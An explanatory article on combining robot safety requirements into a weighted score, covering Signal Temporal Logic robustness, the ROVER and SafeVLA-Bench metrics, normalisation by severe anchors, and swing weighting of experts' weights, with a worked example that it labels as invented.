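# Weighted safety scores for comparing robot control policies

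## What a weighted safety score is

A weighted safety score is a single number that summarizes how well a robot's control program meets several safety requirements. An evaluator uses recorded runs to measure how well the program meets each requirement, multiplies each measurement by a weight, and adds the results. Domain experts set each weight according to how much the requirement matters. In November 2025, Kristy Sakano, Jianyu An, Dinesh Manocha and Huan Xu of the University of Maryland first posted ROVER, a method for checking robots that includes one such formula.

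### Policies, runs and specifications

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A delivery robot's policy, for example, might take in distance readings and camera images many times a second and output a speed and a turning rate. Most recent policies are neural networks that learned from demonstrations or by trial and error, so nobody can tell from the code how the robot will behave when a person steps in front of it. But an evaluator can let the robot drive and record what happens. Each complete recording is called a run (papers also say rollout or trace). It is a table with a row for each time step and a column for each quantity of interest, such as speed or the distance to the nearest person.

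A specification is a single safety requirement that is precise enough for a program to check on a run. For example, a program can check "Keep at least 0.5 m from every person for the whole run" if the recording includes the robot's distance from each person, but "Drive carefully near people" is too vague to check.

### Why success rate is not enough

The usual measure of a policy is its success rate, the percentage of runs in which the robot completed its task. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes it as the dominant metric in robot learning, and criticizes papers for often reporting it with little information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. The paper recommends reporting other metrics alongside success rate.

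Even better reporting would leave a gap in safety information, because a success check normally measures only whether the robot reached the goal. A robot told to put a bottle on a shelf can pass the check even if it slams the bottle into the shelf and knocks over a salt shaker.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *SafeVLA-Bench*. They ran 24 vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). They kept the tasks and success checks unchanged and added eight kinds of safety requirement, including a limit of 200 newtons on contact force and a limit of 5 mm on how far the robot may push an object that isn't part of the task. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their LIBERO runs but broke at least one safety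 requirement in 18 to 28% of runs. On RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one, depending on the policy.

The policies also rank differently on safety than on success. On LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but met all the requirements in fewer runs (72.0% against 77.4%). The policy with the highest success rate in the kitchen ranked sixth of nine on safety.

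A policy's success rate is some evidence of its safety. Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones, so a policy that fails a lot probably also bumps into things. Within one group of tasks, though, the ranking by success only weakly predicted the ranking by safety. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.34. The absolute percentages warrant some caution because they depend on where the limits are set, and because the contact forces come from a physics simulator that smooths short impacts. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a requirement, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit more than with the policies. The rankings are more robust than the percentages, since moderate changes to the limits left the order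 of the policies largely unchanged.

### Writing a requirement in Signal Temporal Logic

To check requirements by program, ROVER and SafeVLA-Bench both write them in Signal Temporal Logic, or STL, a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it. A speed limit for a run of length T looks like this:

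G[0,T] (v ≤ 1.5)

The formula means that at every moment from the start of the run to its end, the speed v is at most 1.5 metres per second. The letter G stands for "globally" and means "always". The letter F stands for "finally" and means "eventually", so the condition must hold at least once within the interval in brackets. For example, F[0,60] (d < 0.3) requires a robot to come within 0.3 m of its destination at some point in the first minute.

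The language also has "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and a writer can nest the pieces. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal that must drop below 1 within 600 time units of each trigger and then stay there for at least 300. Many safety rules for robots have this form. For instance, a rule against lingering may let the robot pass close to an obstacle as long as it soon moves away.

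### Robustness

A program can answer each of these formulas with yes or no for a given run, but that answer doesn't show how large a violation is. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that a signal that passes a limit c counts as a violation whether it passes c slightly or by a wide margin. Fan and colleagues give an example with forces, in which a contact of 201 newtons and an impact of 500 newtons both violate a 200-newton ceiling and get the same result.

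Robustness replaces the yes or no with a signed margin. It is positive when the run meets the specification and negative when the run breaks it, and its size shows by how much. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the rules for computing it, and they are short:

- For a condition "f(s) below the limit d" at a single moment t, the margin is d − f(sₜ), the room left under the limit.
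- For "always", robustness is the smallest margin over the interval.
- For "eventually", it is the largest.
- For two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two values.

Suppose the speed limit is 1.5 m/s and the robot's speed at four successive time steps is 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.3 m/s. The margins (limit minus speed) are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2 m/s. The robustness of "always at most 1.5 m/s" is the smallest margin, −0.2 m/s, because one violation breaks the rule. If the rule only required the speed to be at most 1.5 m/s at least once, the robustness would be the largest margin, 0.3 m/s, because one compliant step would be enough. For the "always" rule, a robustness of zero means the robot reached the limit without exceeding it, which "at most" allows.

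Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, show what the margin adds on a task in which a robot arm has to place a chocolate pudding in a basket. One run succeeded by 0.056 mm. Another, with the pudding in much the same place near the edge, failed by 14.9 mm. In a third, the robot put a juice carton in the basket instead and failed by 448.5 mm. The success rate records one success and two failures, while the margins show that the first two runs were similar and the third was very different.

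Robustness also provides a guarantee that is useful for robots with noisy sensors. Donzé and Maler state that if a run has robustness r, the verdict does not change under any disturbance that moves the measured margins by less than the absolute value of r at every moment. For example, a run that kept the speed limit with 0.1 m/s to spare would still have kept it if the speedometer had been off by 0.05 m/s.

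The margin does not measure duration. Donzé and Maler draw several signals that reach the same peak, one for most of the interval and another only in a brief spike, and all get the same robustness for "eventually". The same is true of "always" with the signs reversed. A robot that reaches 1.7 m/s for a tenth of a second and a robot that drives at 1.7 m/s for a full minute both receive −0.2. Donzé and Maler define a separate robustness in time for this reason.

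### ROVER's two roles and its formula

Sakano and colleagues took their set-up from certification, where an authority often has to judge a product only by its observable behaviour. They define two roles. The Regulator has the safety requirements and the domain knowledge, but sees only recorded runs, not the network, its training data or the reward used to train it. The Designer owns the policy and can retrain it. The Designer sends runs to the Regulator, which sends back findings on the specifications. The Designer then retrains the policy and sends a new batch of runs.

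Working from runs alone is practical because the computation required for a check depends on the length of the runs and the complexity of the formulas, and hardly at all on the size of the network. But the Regulator can only evaluate what happened in those runs. If no person crossed the robot's path during the recordings, a rule about people will look perfectly satisfied.

With several specifications the Regulator ends up with several sets of findings, and these can pull in different directions, as when a robot that slows down for people starts to miss its delivery times. The first version of the paper, which went by the name SAFE-SMART, left this open: it named prioritising or weighting the rules as future work. The later version, under the name ROVER, added a score:

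S(π) = Σ wᵢ · Mᵢ

Here π is the policy, and i indexes the specifications. Mᵢ is the measurement for specification i over all the recorded runs, and wᵢ is that specification's importance weight, a positive number that domain experts choose. Since robustness is positive when a run meets a requirement, a higher score should mean a safer policy.

The score can be used to compare candidate policies, such as last month's version and this month's or two suppliers' offers, and to guide retraining. A Designer who trains by reinforcement learning gives the policy a numerical reward at each step, and the policy learns whatever behaviour yields the most reward. Reward shaping means changing that reward to teach a wanted behaviour. Sakano and colleagues, for instance, added a penalty for jerky turns when training a small wheeled robot. The weighted terms of the score indicate where such a change would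 matter most.

### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A delivery robot has two candidate policies, A and B. The Regulator has 100 runs of each policy and three "always" rules. No run breaks more than one rule.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay at least 0.5 m from people | 4 runs break it, each by 0.25 m | 1 run breaks it, by 0.5 m: the robot touches a person |
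| 2. Drive at most 1.5 m/s | 10 runs break it, each by 0.2 m/s | 30 runs break it, each by 0.4 m/s |
| 3. Turn at most 1.0 rad/s | 10 runs break it, each by 0.4 rad/s | 50 runs break it, each by 0.4 rad/s |

(A radian per second is a turning rate of about 57 degrees per second.)

Policy A has a violation in 24 of its 100 runs, and Policy B in 81 of its 100. A is plainly better on speed and turning. Distance from people is harder to judge, because A comes too close four times as often, but only B hits somebody. Anyone who combines the three rows into one number has to decide how four close passes compare with one touch, and how many fast corners either is worth.

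### Two difficulties with the formula

ROVER's formula does not settle the matter for A and B as it stands. The measurement Mᵢ is a triple: the total robustness over the runs (TRV), the worst value (LRV) and the average over the violating runs only (AVRV). Multiplying a triple by a weight gives another triple, and so does adding triples together. Written out, the sum is

S(π) = (Σ wᵢ · TRVᵢ, Σ wᵢ · LRVᵢ, Σ wᵢ · AVRVᵢ)

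which is three numbers, and they need not agree on the winner. Rule 1 shows how they can part ways. The worst value is −0.25 m for A and −0.5 m for B, and the averages over violating runs are the same two figures, so both of these favour A. The total is another matter. It also takes in the room that each policy left in the runs that kept the rule, and B kept the rule in 99 runs against A's 96. If the two policies left similar room in those runs, the total favours B. To get a single score somebody has to pick one entry of the triple or decide how to merge the three, and the formula is silent on which.

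The other difficulty is the scale of the measurements. In their survey of related methods, Fan and colleagues note that ROVER does not calibrate its robustness values across formulas. Robustness has the same unit as the quantity the rule limits: metres for Rule 1, metres per second for Rule 2, and radians per second for Rule 3. If the experts give Rule 1 a weight of 3 and Rule 2 a weight of 1, B's worst violations contribute −1.5 and −0.4 to the sum. Recording distance in centimetres changes these contributions to −150 and −0.4, so the speed rule has almost no effect on the score, even though the experts' weights are the same.

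Using one unit throughout would not fix this, because the range of possible values also depends on how the rule is written. Aksaray and colleagues analyze a requirement that a signal keep visiting two regions, each one unit wide. The margin inside a region is the distance to its nearer edge, so even a perfect run cannot score above 0.5. Their example of a run that meets the requirement scores 0.35, and a run that misses a region scores −1. Under the speed rule, a robot that never leaves its charging station scores 1.5.

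## Turning recorded runs into comparable numbers

A weighted sum needs one number per rule for each policy, and the numbers for different rules must be on a common scale. ROVER's formula alone doesn't produce these numbers or make them comparable. Both steps depend on choices the Regulator makes before any expert sets a weight, starting with how to word the rule.

### The wording of a rule

Mensah and Kress-Gazit show how much the wording can matter with a LIBERO task in which a robot arm turns on a stove and puts a moka pot on it. They ran two vision-language-action policies 50 times each. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 runs and π0.5 in all 50. They then checked the successful runs against a limit of 140 newtons on any contact force on the robot, taken from ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Nearly all the runs broke the limit, each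 time while one of the robot's fingers pressed the stove button.

Most of these violations were brief rises above 140 N, but in some runs the robot kept pressing. Mensah and Kress-Gazit therefore wrote a second rule. It requires the force to stay below 280 N throughout, and any force above 140 N to drop below it again within half a second:

(f < 280) and F[0,0.5] (f < 140)

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
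|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 49 | 50 |
| Runs that broke the 140 N limit | 42 (86%) | 47 (94%) |
| Runs that broke the two-part rule | 15 (31%) | 12 (24%) |
| … by a sustained press | 14 | 9 |
| … by a spike above 280 N alone | 1 | 3 |

π0.5 has the higher violation rate under the simple limit, but OpenVLA-OFT has the higher rate under the two-part rule. Both gaps are small for 50 runs, so neither ranking is firm. The drop from 94% to 24%, however, can't be explained by differences between runs, because both rates come from the same 50 recordings and only the rule changed.

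Fan and colleagues found that most force violations in their runs were short too. In the typical LIBERO run that broke the 200 N limit, the longest excess lasted a single control step of 50 milliseconds. Counting only excesses of at least two steps removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365. They still score the peak force because they consider the size of a brief impact more informative than its length. Whether to exclude short contacts depends on what the robot is touching. Half a second of firm pressure probably won't damage a stove button, but a much shorter knock can break a glass.

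Researchers also have to choose the force limit. Fan and colleagues use 200 N and Mensah and Kress-Gazit use 140 N, both citing ISO/TS 15066, which sets separate limits for different regions of the human body. The simulated tasks involve no people, so both limits come from a different setting.

Some rules don't suit every task. Inserting a wine bottle into a rack requires a tilt of about 60°, so every successful run would violate a 15° tilt limit. Fan and colleagues label each task with its relevant features, and their program selects the applicable rules from these labels. For the wine rack, it drops the tilt rule for the whole run, so it can miss a dangerous tilt on the way to the rack. The program excludes dropped rules from the calculation rather than counting them as met. A Regulator who computes a weighted score should do the same, since otherwise a policy gets credit for rules it had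 no opportunity to break.

### Four summaries of many runs

With the rule settled, each run has one robustness value, so 100 runs give the Regulator 100 values per rule. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-SMART*, summarized them with the satisfaction rate, TRV and LRV, and added AVRV in the later ROVER version. For N runs with robustness values r₁ to r_N, the definitions are:

- **Satisfaction rate:** the share of runs in which the robot met the rule.
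- **TRV** (total robustness value): the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N.
- **LRV:** the smallest of the N values. The L stands for "largest" in one part of *SAFE-SMART* and "lowest" in another, but the formula is a minimum.
- **AVRV:** the average of the negative values only, so it covers just the runs that broke the rule.

The satisfaction rate ignores depth. On the distance rule in the invented example it is 96% for Policy A and 99% for Policy B, although only B touched somebody. The other three all use the margins. Each of them can mislead, and Sakano and colleagues' own results contain examples. They evaluated a car in the racing game Mario Kart and a small wheeled robot, before and after retraining, with 100 runs each time. Four of their rules, with the figures from *SAFE-SMART*, are:

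| Rule | Violating runs, before → after | TRV, before → after | LRV, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (game) | 70 → 17 | −13 → 1008 | −12 → −10 |
| Stay on track (game) | 92 → 1 | −1740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| No sharp turns (robot) | 91 → 64 | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Don't linger near obstacles (robot) | 55 → 33 | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

#### The worst value

Retraining did not change LRV for three of the four rules. The car left the track for too long in 92 of 100 runs before retraining and in one afterwards, yet LRV was −19 both times. LRV is a minimum, so only the worst run affects it.

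LRV also depends on the number of runs, because an additional run can lower the minimum but can't raise it. If a policy causes a serious violation in 1% of its runs on average, a batch of 100 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a batch of 1,000 almost certainly will. A supplier who sends fewer recordings will therefore tend to have a better LRV. In the example, B touched a person in one run out of 100. If the Regulator had received a random half of those runs, there would have been a 50% chance that the half excluded the touch, in which case B's LRV on the distance rule would have been zero or better.

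So LRV is only comparable between policies with the same number of runs, and even then it's noisy. It is still useful to a Designer, who can look up the run that produced it and see what went wrong.

#### The total

TRV uses every run, but the margins in good runs offset the violations in bad ones. Before retraining, the robot lingered near obstacles in 55 of its 100 runs, yet the TRV for that rule was positive (2.05). The offset is clearer for the game's speed rule, where the totals calculated from the figures in ROVER are about −801 for the 70 runs that broke the limit and about +788 for the 30 that kept it. They sum to −13, or −0.13 per run, which ROVER's severity bands class as marginal. But the violating runs exceeded the limit by 11.4 on average, close to the worst value of 12. The sum is near zero because the car stayed below the limit by an average of 26 in the other 30 runs.

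The same thing can happen to A and B. On the speed rule, A exceeds the limit in 10 runs by 0.2 m/s, and B in 30 runs by 0.4 m/s. Suppose that in the remaining runs A's top speed is 1.4 m/s and B's is 1.2 m/s. Then TRV is

- for A: 90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.2 = 7
- for B: 70 × 0.3 − 30 × 0.4 = 9

B breaks the rule three times as often and by twice as much, but it has the better total because it drives slowly the rest of the time.

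Giving credit for margin inside a limit has some merit, because a policy that always stays just inside the limit is more likely to cross it when a sensor is slightly off or the floor is slippery. Sakano and colleagues interpret a high TRV in roughly this way, as a sign that the system is reliable under normal conditions. But a wide margin in one run doesn't undo a violation in another. A regulator who values margin can report it as a separate measurement, so that it doesn't cancel violations.

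A smaller problem is that TRV has two meanings. Sakano and colleagues define it as a sum in both versions of the paper, but the tables in ROVER show the totals from *SAFE-SMART* divided by 100, making them averages per run. The sum and the average rank policies the same way only if each policy has the same number of runs. With a sum, a policy's TRV could rise from 7 to 14 if it repeated the same behaviour for another 100 runs.

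#### The average over violating runs

AVRV leaves out the good runs, so they can't offset the bad ones. But it can appear to worsen even when fewer runs violate a rule, as it did in ROVER's results for the "Wait to Accelerate" rule in the racing game. Retraining reduced the number of violating runs from 13 to 5 out of 100, but AVRV went from −1.56 to −2.13.

Multiplying each average by the number of violating runs gives the total shortfall, which fell by almost half, from about 20.3 before retraining (13 × 1.56) to about 10.7 afterwards (5 × 2.13). The average got worse because the number of violating runs fell by a larger proportion than the total shortfall.

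For example, if three runs break a rule by 1, 1 and 4, their average shortfall is 2. If retraining fixes the two mild violations and leaves the severe one unchanged, the average rises to 4. AVRV becomes twice as bad, even though the policy improved in two runs and got worse in none. A Designer who trained against AVRV alone could improve it by adding mild violations. If a policy never breaks the rule, AVRV is undefined because there are no violations to average, so the Regulator has to adopt a convention, such as counting it as zero.

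### From three values to one

The simplest way to reduce ROVER's triple to one number is to keep one entry and drop the other two, but the score then has all the faults of that entry.

Another possibility is a weighted sum within each rule, such as a · TRV + b · LRV + c · AVRV. The three values have the same unit, so adding them is meaningful. But TRV has to be an average per run, because a sum over 100 runs would far outweigh the other two values. For the speed rule after retraining, the summed TRV is 1008 and LRV is −10. The experts would also have to agree on a, b and c, in addition to the importance weights, and it's hard to say what would make one choice of these numbers right. The weighted sum would also keep the flaws of the individual values. For example, the AVRV term would still count against the policy that improved on "Wait to Accelerate".

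A better option is to multiply AVRV by the share of runs that broke the rule and ignore the minus sign. The result is the mean shortfall per run:

mean shortfall = (share of violating runs) × |AVRV| = (1/N) · Σ max(0, −rⱼ)

The expression max(0, −rⱼ) is the depth of the violation in run j, or zero if the robot kept the rule. Its mean over all runs, the mean shortfall, equals the share of runs that broke the rule times the average depth in those runs. For "Wait to Accelerate", the mean shortfall fell from 0.13 × 1.56 = 0.203 before retraining to 0.05 × 2.13 = 0.107 afterwards, so it reflects the improvement. Fan and colleagues split their severity measure in the same way, into the share of unsafe runs and the average depth in those runs, but they take each run's depth from its worst rule.

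The mean shortfall avoids the faults described above. Good runs count as zero, so they cannot cancel bad ones. Adding runs makes it more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Fixing any violation, mild or severe, reduces it. TRV per run mixes two quantities, since it equals the mean room minus the mean shortfall. For the speed rule before retraining, it is 7.88 − 8.01 = −0.13.

Ten violations of 0.1 add up to the same shortfall as one violation of 1.0. A Regulator who cares about the difference can also publish the satisfaction rate and the worst value. Because a larger shortfall is worse, the weighted sum is a penalty, so the safer policy has the lower total unless the Regulator negates the sum.

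### The effect of units

The mean shortfall still has the unit of the quantity that the rule limits. ROVER's results for the racing game show what different units do to a weighted sum. Retraining raised TRV per run by 10.21 for the speed rule, 18.2 for the track rule and 0.61 for "Wait to Accelerate". Sakano and colleagues do not add these gains together, but a score with equal weights would. The following shares are simple arithmetic on their figures:

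| Rule | Gain in TRV per run | Share of total gain | Share with speed in m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 10.21 | 35% | 1% |
| Stay on track | 18.2 | 63% | 96% |
| Wait to Accelerate | 0.61 | 2% | 3% |

With equal weights, "Wait to Accelerate" supplies 2% of the improvement. Sakano and colleagues give the speed limit in metres per minute. Converting speeds to metres per second divides the speed gain by 60, which reduces the speed rule's share from 35% to 1% (last column), even though the car's driving and the experts' judgments are unchanged.

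The track rule has the largest share, at 63%. Its published figures fit exactly if every run that kept the rule has a robustness of 1 and every run that broke it has −19. The total is then 8 × 1 − 92 × 19 = −1740 before retraining and 99 × 1 − 1 × 19 = 80 afterwards. So the rule is in effect a yes-or-no check, and −19 probably reflects how the game's software numbers its surfaces, not how far the car strayed. Each run that went from breaking the rule to keeping it added 20 to the total. If the check had returned 1 and −1 instead, the average gain would have been 1.82 per run, and the track rule's share would have been 14%.

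*SAFE-SMART* also has a rule for finishing a lap in time, and there the values are 1 for success and 0 for failure. One more good run was therefore worth 20 points on one yes-or-no rule and 1 point on another. (The zeros cause a further problem, because the paper defines a robustness of zero as just meeting the rule, while its table counts those 14 runs as failures.)

Units can also distort the result within a single rule if the rule combines several quantities. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that a formula with "or" takes the larger of two margins even if they have different units, and that the result then has no direct physical meaning. "And" has the same problem, since it takes the smaller margin. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot whose position, on a scale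 from 0 to 10, must be above 5, and whose battery charge, on a scale from 0 to 100, must be above 30. At position 6, the position margin is 1. The battery margin is 1 at a charge of 31 and 70 at a charge of 100, so the robustness is 1 whether the battery is barely above its minimum or full. If we divide each margin by the length of its scale, the position margin becomes 0.1 and the battery margin at a charge of 31 becomes 0.01, so the low battery now determines the result.

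Dividing every value by the same large number can make a large safety margin look small. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers a rule that a car must either stay below a speed of 50 for a while or bring its engine above 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point. The speed margin in its example is 45 out of a possible 50, while the engine margin can be as large as 2,100. Dividing both by 2,100 shrinks the speed margin to about 0.02, so a car far below the speed limit seems close to breaking it. The paper proposes scaling each value by the range of the part of the formula that produced it.

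Another approach is to compress all margins with an S-shaped curve. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. This works well there to stop extreme values from dominating the training of a prediction model, but it is less well suited to a safety score. The result still depends on the unit, so a pass that is 0.25 m too close gets −0.24 when measured in metres and −1.00 in centimetres. With forces in newtons, an excess of 3 N and an excess of 300 N both come out at about −1.

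### Severe anchors and normalised shortfall

A better scale starts from the requirement itself. For each rule, Fan and colleagues choose a second value beyond the limit, the severe anchor, at which a violation counts as fully severe. They then measure how far a run got from the limit towards the anchor. With robustness ρ and the distance Δ between limit and anchor, the normalised shortfall of a run is

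d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ)

The inner part, max(0, −ρ), is zero for a run that follows the rule and equals the depth of the violation otherwise. Dividing by Δ removes the unit, and the outer minimum caps the result at 1. For example, if the limit is 200 N and the anchor is 400 N, Δ is 200 N. A contact of 201 N gives d = 0.005, 300 N gives 0.5, and 500 N gives 1.

These are the main limits and anchors in SafeVLA-Bench:

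| Requirement | Limit | Severe anchor | Basis for the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 200 N | 400 N | Ratio of brief to sustained force limits in ISO/TS 15066 |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm | 10 mm | Difference between touching and pushing |
| Tilt of a held object | 15° | 30° | A cup of water spills |
| Slip of a held object | 2 cm | 5 cm | The object has clearly fallen |
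| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 174 N·m | Twice the rated limit of the arm's first four joints |
| Arm touches itself | never | none | Any contact counts as 1 |

The anchors vary in quality. Fan and colleagues describe the factor of two for forces as a heuristic, because the specification defines it for contact between robots and people. The anchors for tilt and movement are rules of thumb. The torque limit is generous for the wrist joints, whose own limit is 12 N·m, but no policy exceeded even 87 N·m, so that anchor never applied. Fan and colleagues set all the anchors independently of the policies being evaluated. Anyone who disagrees with an anchor can change it and recompute the results from the same recordings.

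Fan and colleagues warn that equal values of d do not mean equal harm. An anchor marks the point where a violation is clearly beyond what the rule was meant to tolerate. Pushing a salt shaker 10 mm and hitting a cupboard with 400 N both reach their anchors, so both have d = 1, though few people would consider them equally bad. Normalising puts the measurements on one scale, but the importance weights still have to express how much each kind of violation matters. Normalising also makes the experts' job clearer, because they can compare definite events, such as a 10 mm push and a 400 N impact, instead of "one unit" of displacement and "one unit" of force.

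Because of the cap, all violations beyond the anchor get the same value of d, whether the force is 500 N or 5,000 N. Without the cap, a single extreme reading could outweigh hundreds of ordinary runs, and in a physics simulator such a reading may well be an error. If violations beyond the anchor are common, the anchor is probably too close to the limit.

The results also depend on the limits. Fan and colleagues recalculated their severity index, which averages the worst d in each run, with different force limits. On the kitchen tasks, the index was 0.54 with a limit of 100 N, 0.25 with the usual 200 N and 0.07 with 500 N. A normalised shortfall is therefore only meaningful alongside its limit and anchor, so a regulator who publishes scores should publish those too.

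Dividing by the full range of a quantity, as *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* does, also removes the unit. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* similarly recommends known operating bounds. But such a range can be a poor scale for safety. For example, two delivery robots with top speeds of 3.5 m/s and 5.5 m/s might both exceed a 1.5 m/s limit by 0.4 m/s. If we divide by the distance from the limit to the top speed, the first has a depth of 0.2 and the second 0.1, even though a pedestrian would encounter both at the same speed. A severe anchor depends on what happens to people and objects, so it can be the same for both robots.

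### The example on a common scale

For the invented delivery robots, let the severe anchors be contact with a person (a distance of 0 m), a speed of 2.5 m/s and a turning rate of 2.0 rad/s. The distances from limit to anchor are then 0.5 m, 1.0 m/s and 1.0 rad/s. One of A's close passes is 0.25 m short of the required distance, so its d is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. B's touch has d = 1. Averaging over all 100 runs, with zero for each run that kept the rule, gives the mean normalised shortfalls:

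| Rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distance from people | 4 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.02 | 1 × 1.0 / 100 = 0.01 |
| 2. Speed | 10 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.02 | 30 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.12 |
| 3. Turning | 10 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.04 | 50 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.20 |

Lower is better, so A does better on speed and turning, and B does better on distance. These six numbers do not depend on units. For example, in centimetres, A's close pass is 25/50, which is still 0.5.

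The first row rates B as twice as safe around people as A, even though B is the one that hit somebody. This happens because d grows in a straight line from limit to anchor, so two violations that go halfway count as much as one that goes all the way. A regulator who thinks a collision is much worse than two close passes can square each d before averaging. The four close passes then contribute 0.25 each, and both policies get 0.01. With a steeper curve, B would come out worse. The right curve depends on how bad a near miss is compared with a collision, which the data can't settle.

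Distance also cannot fall below zero, so this rule does not distinguish between brushing someone's sleeve and knocking them over. The Regulator would need a separate rule on contact force to capture the difference.

The choice of anchors also affects how much each rule counts relative to the others. If the speed anchor were 2.0 m/s instead of 2.5 m/s, Δ would be 0.5 m/s and both policies' speed shortfalls would double, to 0.04 and 0.24. Doubling the weight of the speed rule would have the same effect on the score. The Regulator should therefore settle the anchors before asking experts for weights, and review the weights if an anchor later changes.

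### Scaling by the best and worst policy

A common shortcut avoids the work of choosing anchors. For each rule, the best policy in the comparison gets 1, the worst gets 0, and any others fall in between in proportion. This removes the units just as well and needs no outside knowledge, but the scale then depends on which policies are in the comparison.

Apply this to A and B with equal weights. B is best on distance, and A is best on speed and turning, so A averages 0.67 and B 0.33. Now a third supplier offers Policy C, also invented, with mean shortfalls of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.60. C is no better than A on any rule and much worse on two, so nobody would choose it. The scaled values become:

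| | Distance | Speed | Turning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Policy B | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Policy C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now beats A, although neither the policies nor the recordings have changed. C is so bad at speed and turning that it stretches the scale for both rules, which makes B's shortfalls look minor. C matches A on distance, so the distance scale doesn't change, and the 0.01 gap between A and B still spans the full range from 0 to 1. A supplier with two policies could exploit this by entering a poor one to help the other. The shortcut also makes it impossible to track progress, because last month's scores change whenever a new version is added.

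With fixed anchors, adding C does not change the average shortfall of A or B over the three rules. The averages are 0.027 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.37 for C.

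## Getting the weights from experts

The averages at the end of the comparison with Policy C gave each rule equal weight. With the example's anchors, a run in which the robot touches a person therefore scores no worse than one in which it takes a corner at 2.0 rad/s. A regulator who disagrees needs weights from people who know how much harm each kind of violation does.

### Weights and ranges

The obvious approach is to ask experts how important each rule is, and decision software makes this easy. Aalto University's *Web-HIPRE Help* describes a direct method in which the user types a weight for each criterion or moves a slider, then clicks a button that scales the weights to add up to one.

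In a weighted sum, however, a weight multiplies the normalised shortfall, so it sets the penalty for a run that reaches the severe anchor rather than measuring importance in general. The ratio of two weights determines how much one requirement can worsen, for a given improvement in the other, without changing the score. If Rule 1 has twice the weight of Rule 2, a fall of 0.01 in the mean shortfall on Rule 1 offsets a rise of 0.02 in the mean shortfall on Rule 2.

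A rule's weight has to reflect the size of the change it covers. Most experts would probably say that distance from people matters more than speed. But if the Regulator had put the severe anchor for distance at 0.45 m instead of at contact, the full weight of the distance rule would apply to a robot that passes 5 cm too close. Hardly anyone would call that worse than driving at 2.5 m/s, so the weight would have to be much smaller, even though keeping away from people would be just as important.

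Decision analysts have long known about this problem. In their 1976 book, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa treated weights as trade-offs between stated amounts. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual, describes the book as the first complete exposition of the field. Keeney later listed judging importance without ranges as a common mistake in value trade-offs. Parnell and Trainor (2009) write that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory still assess weights from importance alone.

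Experts don't reliably correct for the range by themselves, either. In the early 1990s, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber changed the ranges and asked people for their weights again, and the participants adjusted their weights too little.

The same mistake explains why adding Policy C reversed the order of A and B when the scale ran from the worst policy to the best. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, the ranking should be the same whether a scale runs between the best and worst options present or between fixed points, but this is true only if the weights change in proportion to the ranges. C widened the range of the speed scale from 0.10 to 0.48 and that of the turning scale from 0.16 to 0.56, while the weights stayed equal. If the two weights had grown in the same proportions, A would have kept its lead.

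### Swing weighting

Swing weighting puts the range into the question. Experts judge the value of a definite change, called a swing, from a bad level to a good one. For the delivery robot, each swing runs from the severe anchor to compliance. (The experts' answers, like the rest of the example, are invented.)

The Regulator describes three faulty runs. In one the robot touches a person, in another it drives at 2.5 m/s, and in the last it turns at 2.0 rad/s. Each run breaks one rule and keeps the other two. The experts then work through these steps:

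1. They decide which run they would repair if they could repair only one. They choose the touch, and its repair gets 100 points.
2. They decide which run they would repair next, and how much that is worth compared with the 100 points. They choose the speeding run and give it 50.
3. They do the same for the turning run and give it 17.
4. The Regulator divides each number by the total, 167.

| Swing in one run | Points | Weight |
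|---|---|---|
| From touching a person to staying 0.5 m away | 100 | 0.6 |
| From 2.5 m/s to 1.5 m/s | 50 | 0.3 |
| From 2.0 rad/s to 1.0 rad/s | 17 | 0.1 |

The points give the relative sizes of the improvements as well as their order, so the Regulator should check them in combination. *Multi-criteria analysis* requires a difference of 20 points on such a scale to represent exactly half the improvement of a difference of 40. Here, 17 points for the turning run and 50 for the speeding run imply that repairing three turning runs is worth about as much as repairing one speeding run. The points also imply that repairing the touch is worth more than repairing the other two runs together (100 against 67). If the experts reject either statement, they need to change the points.

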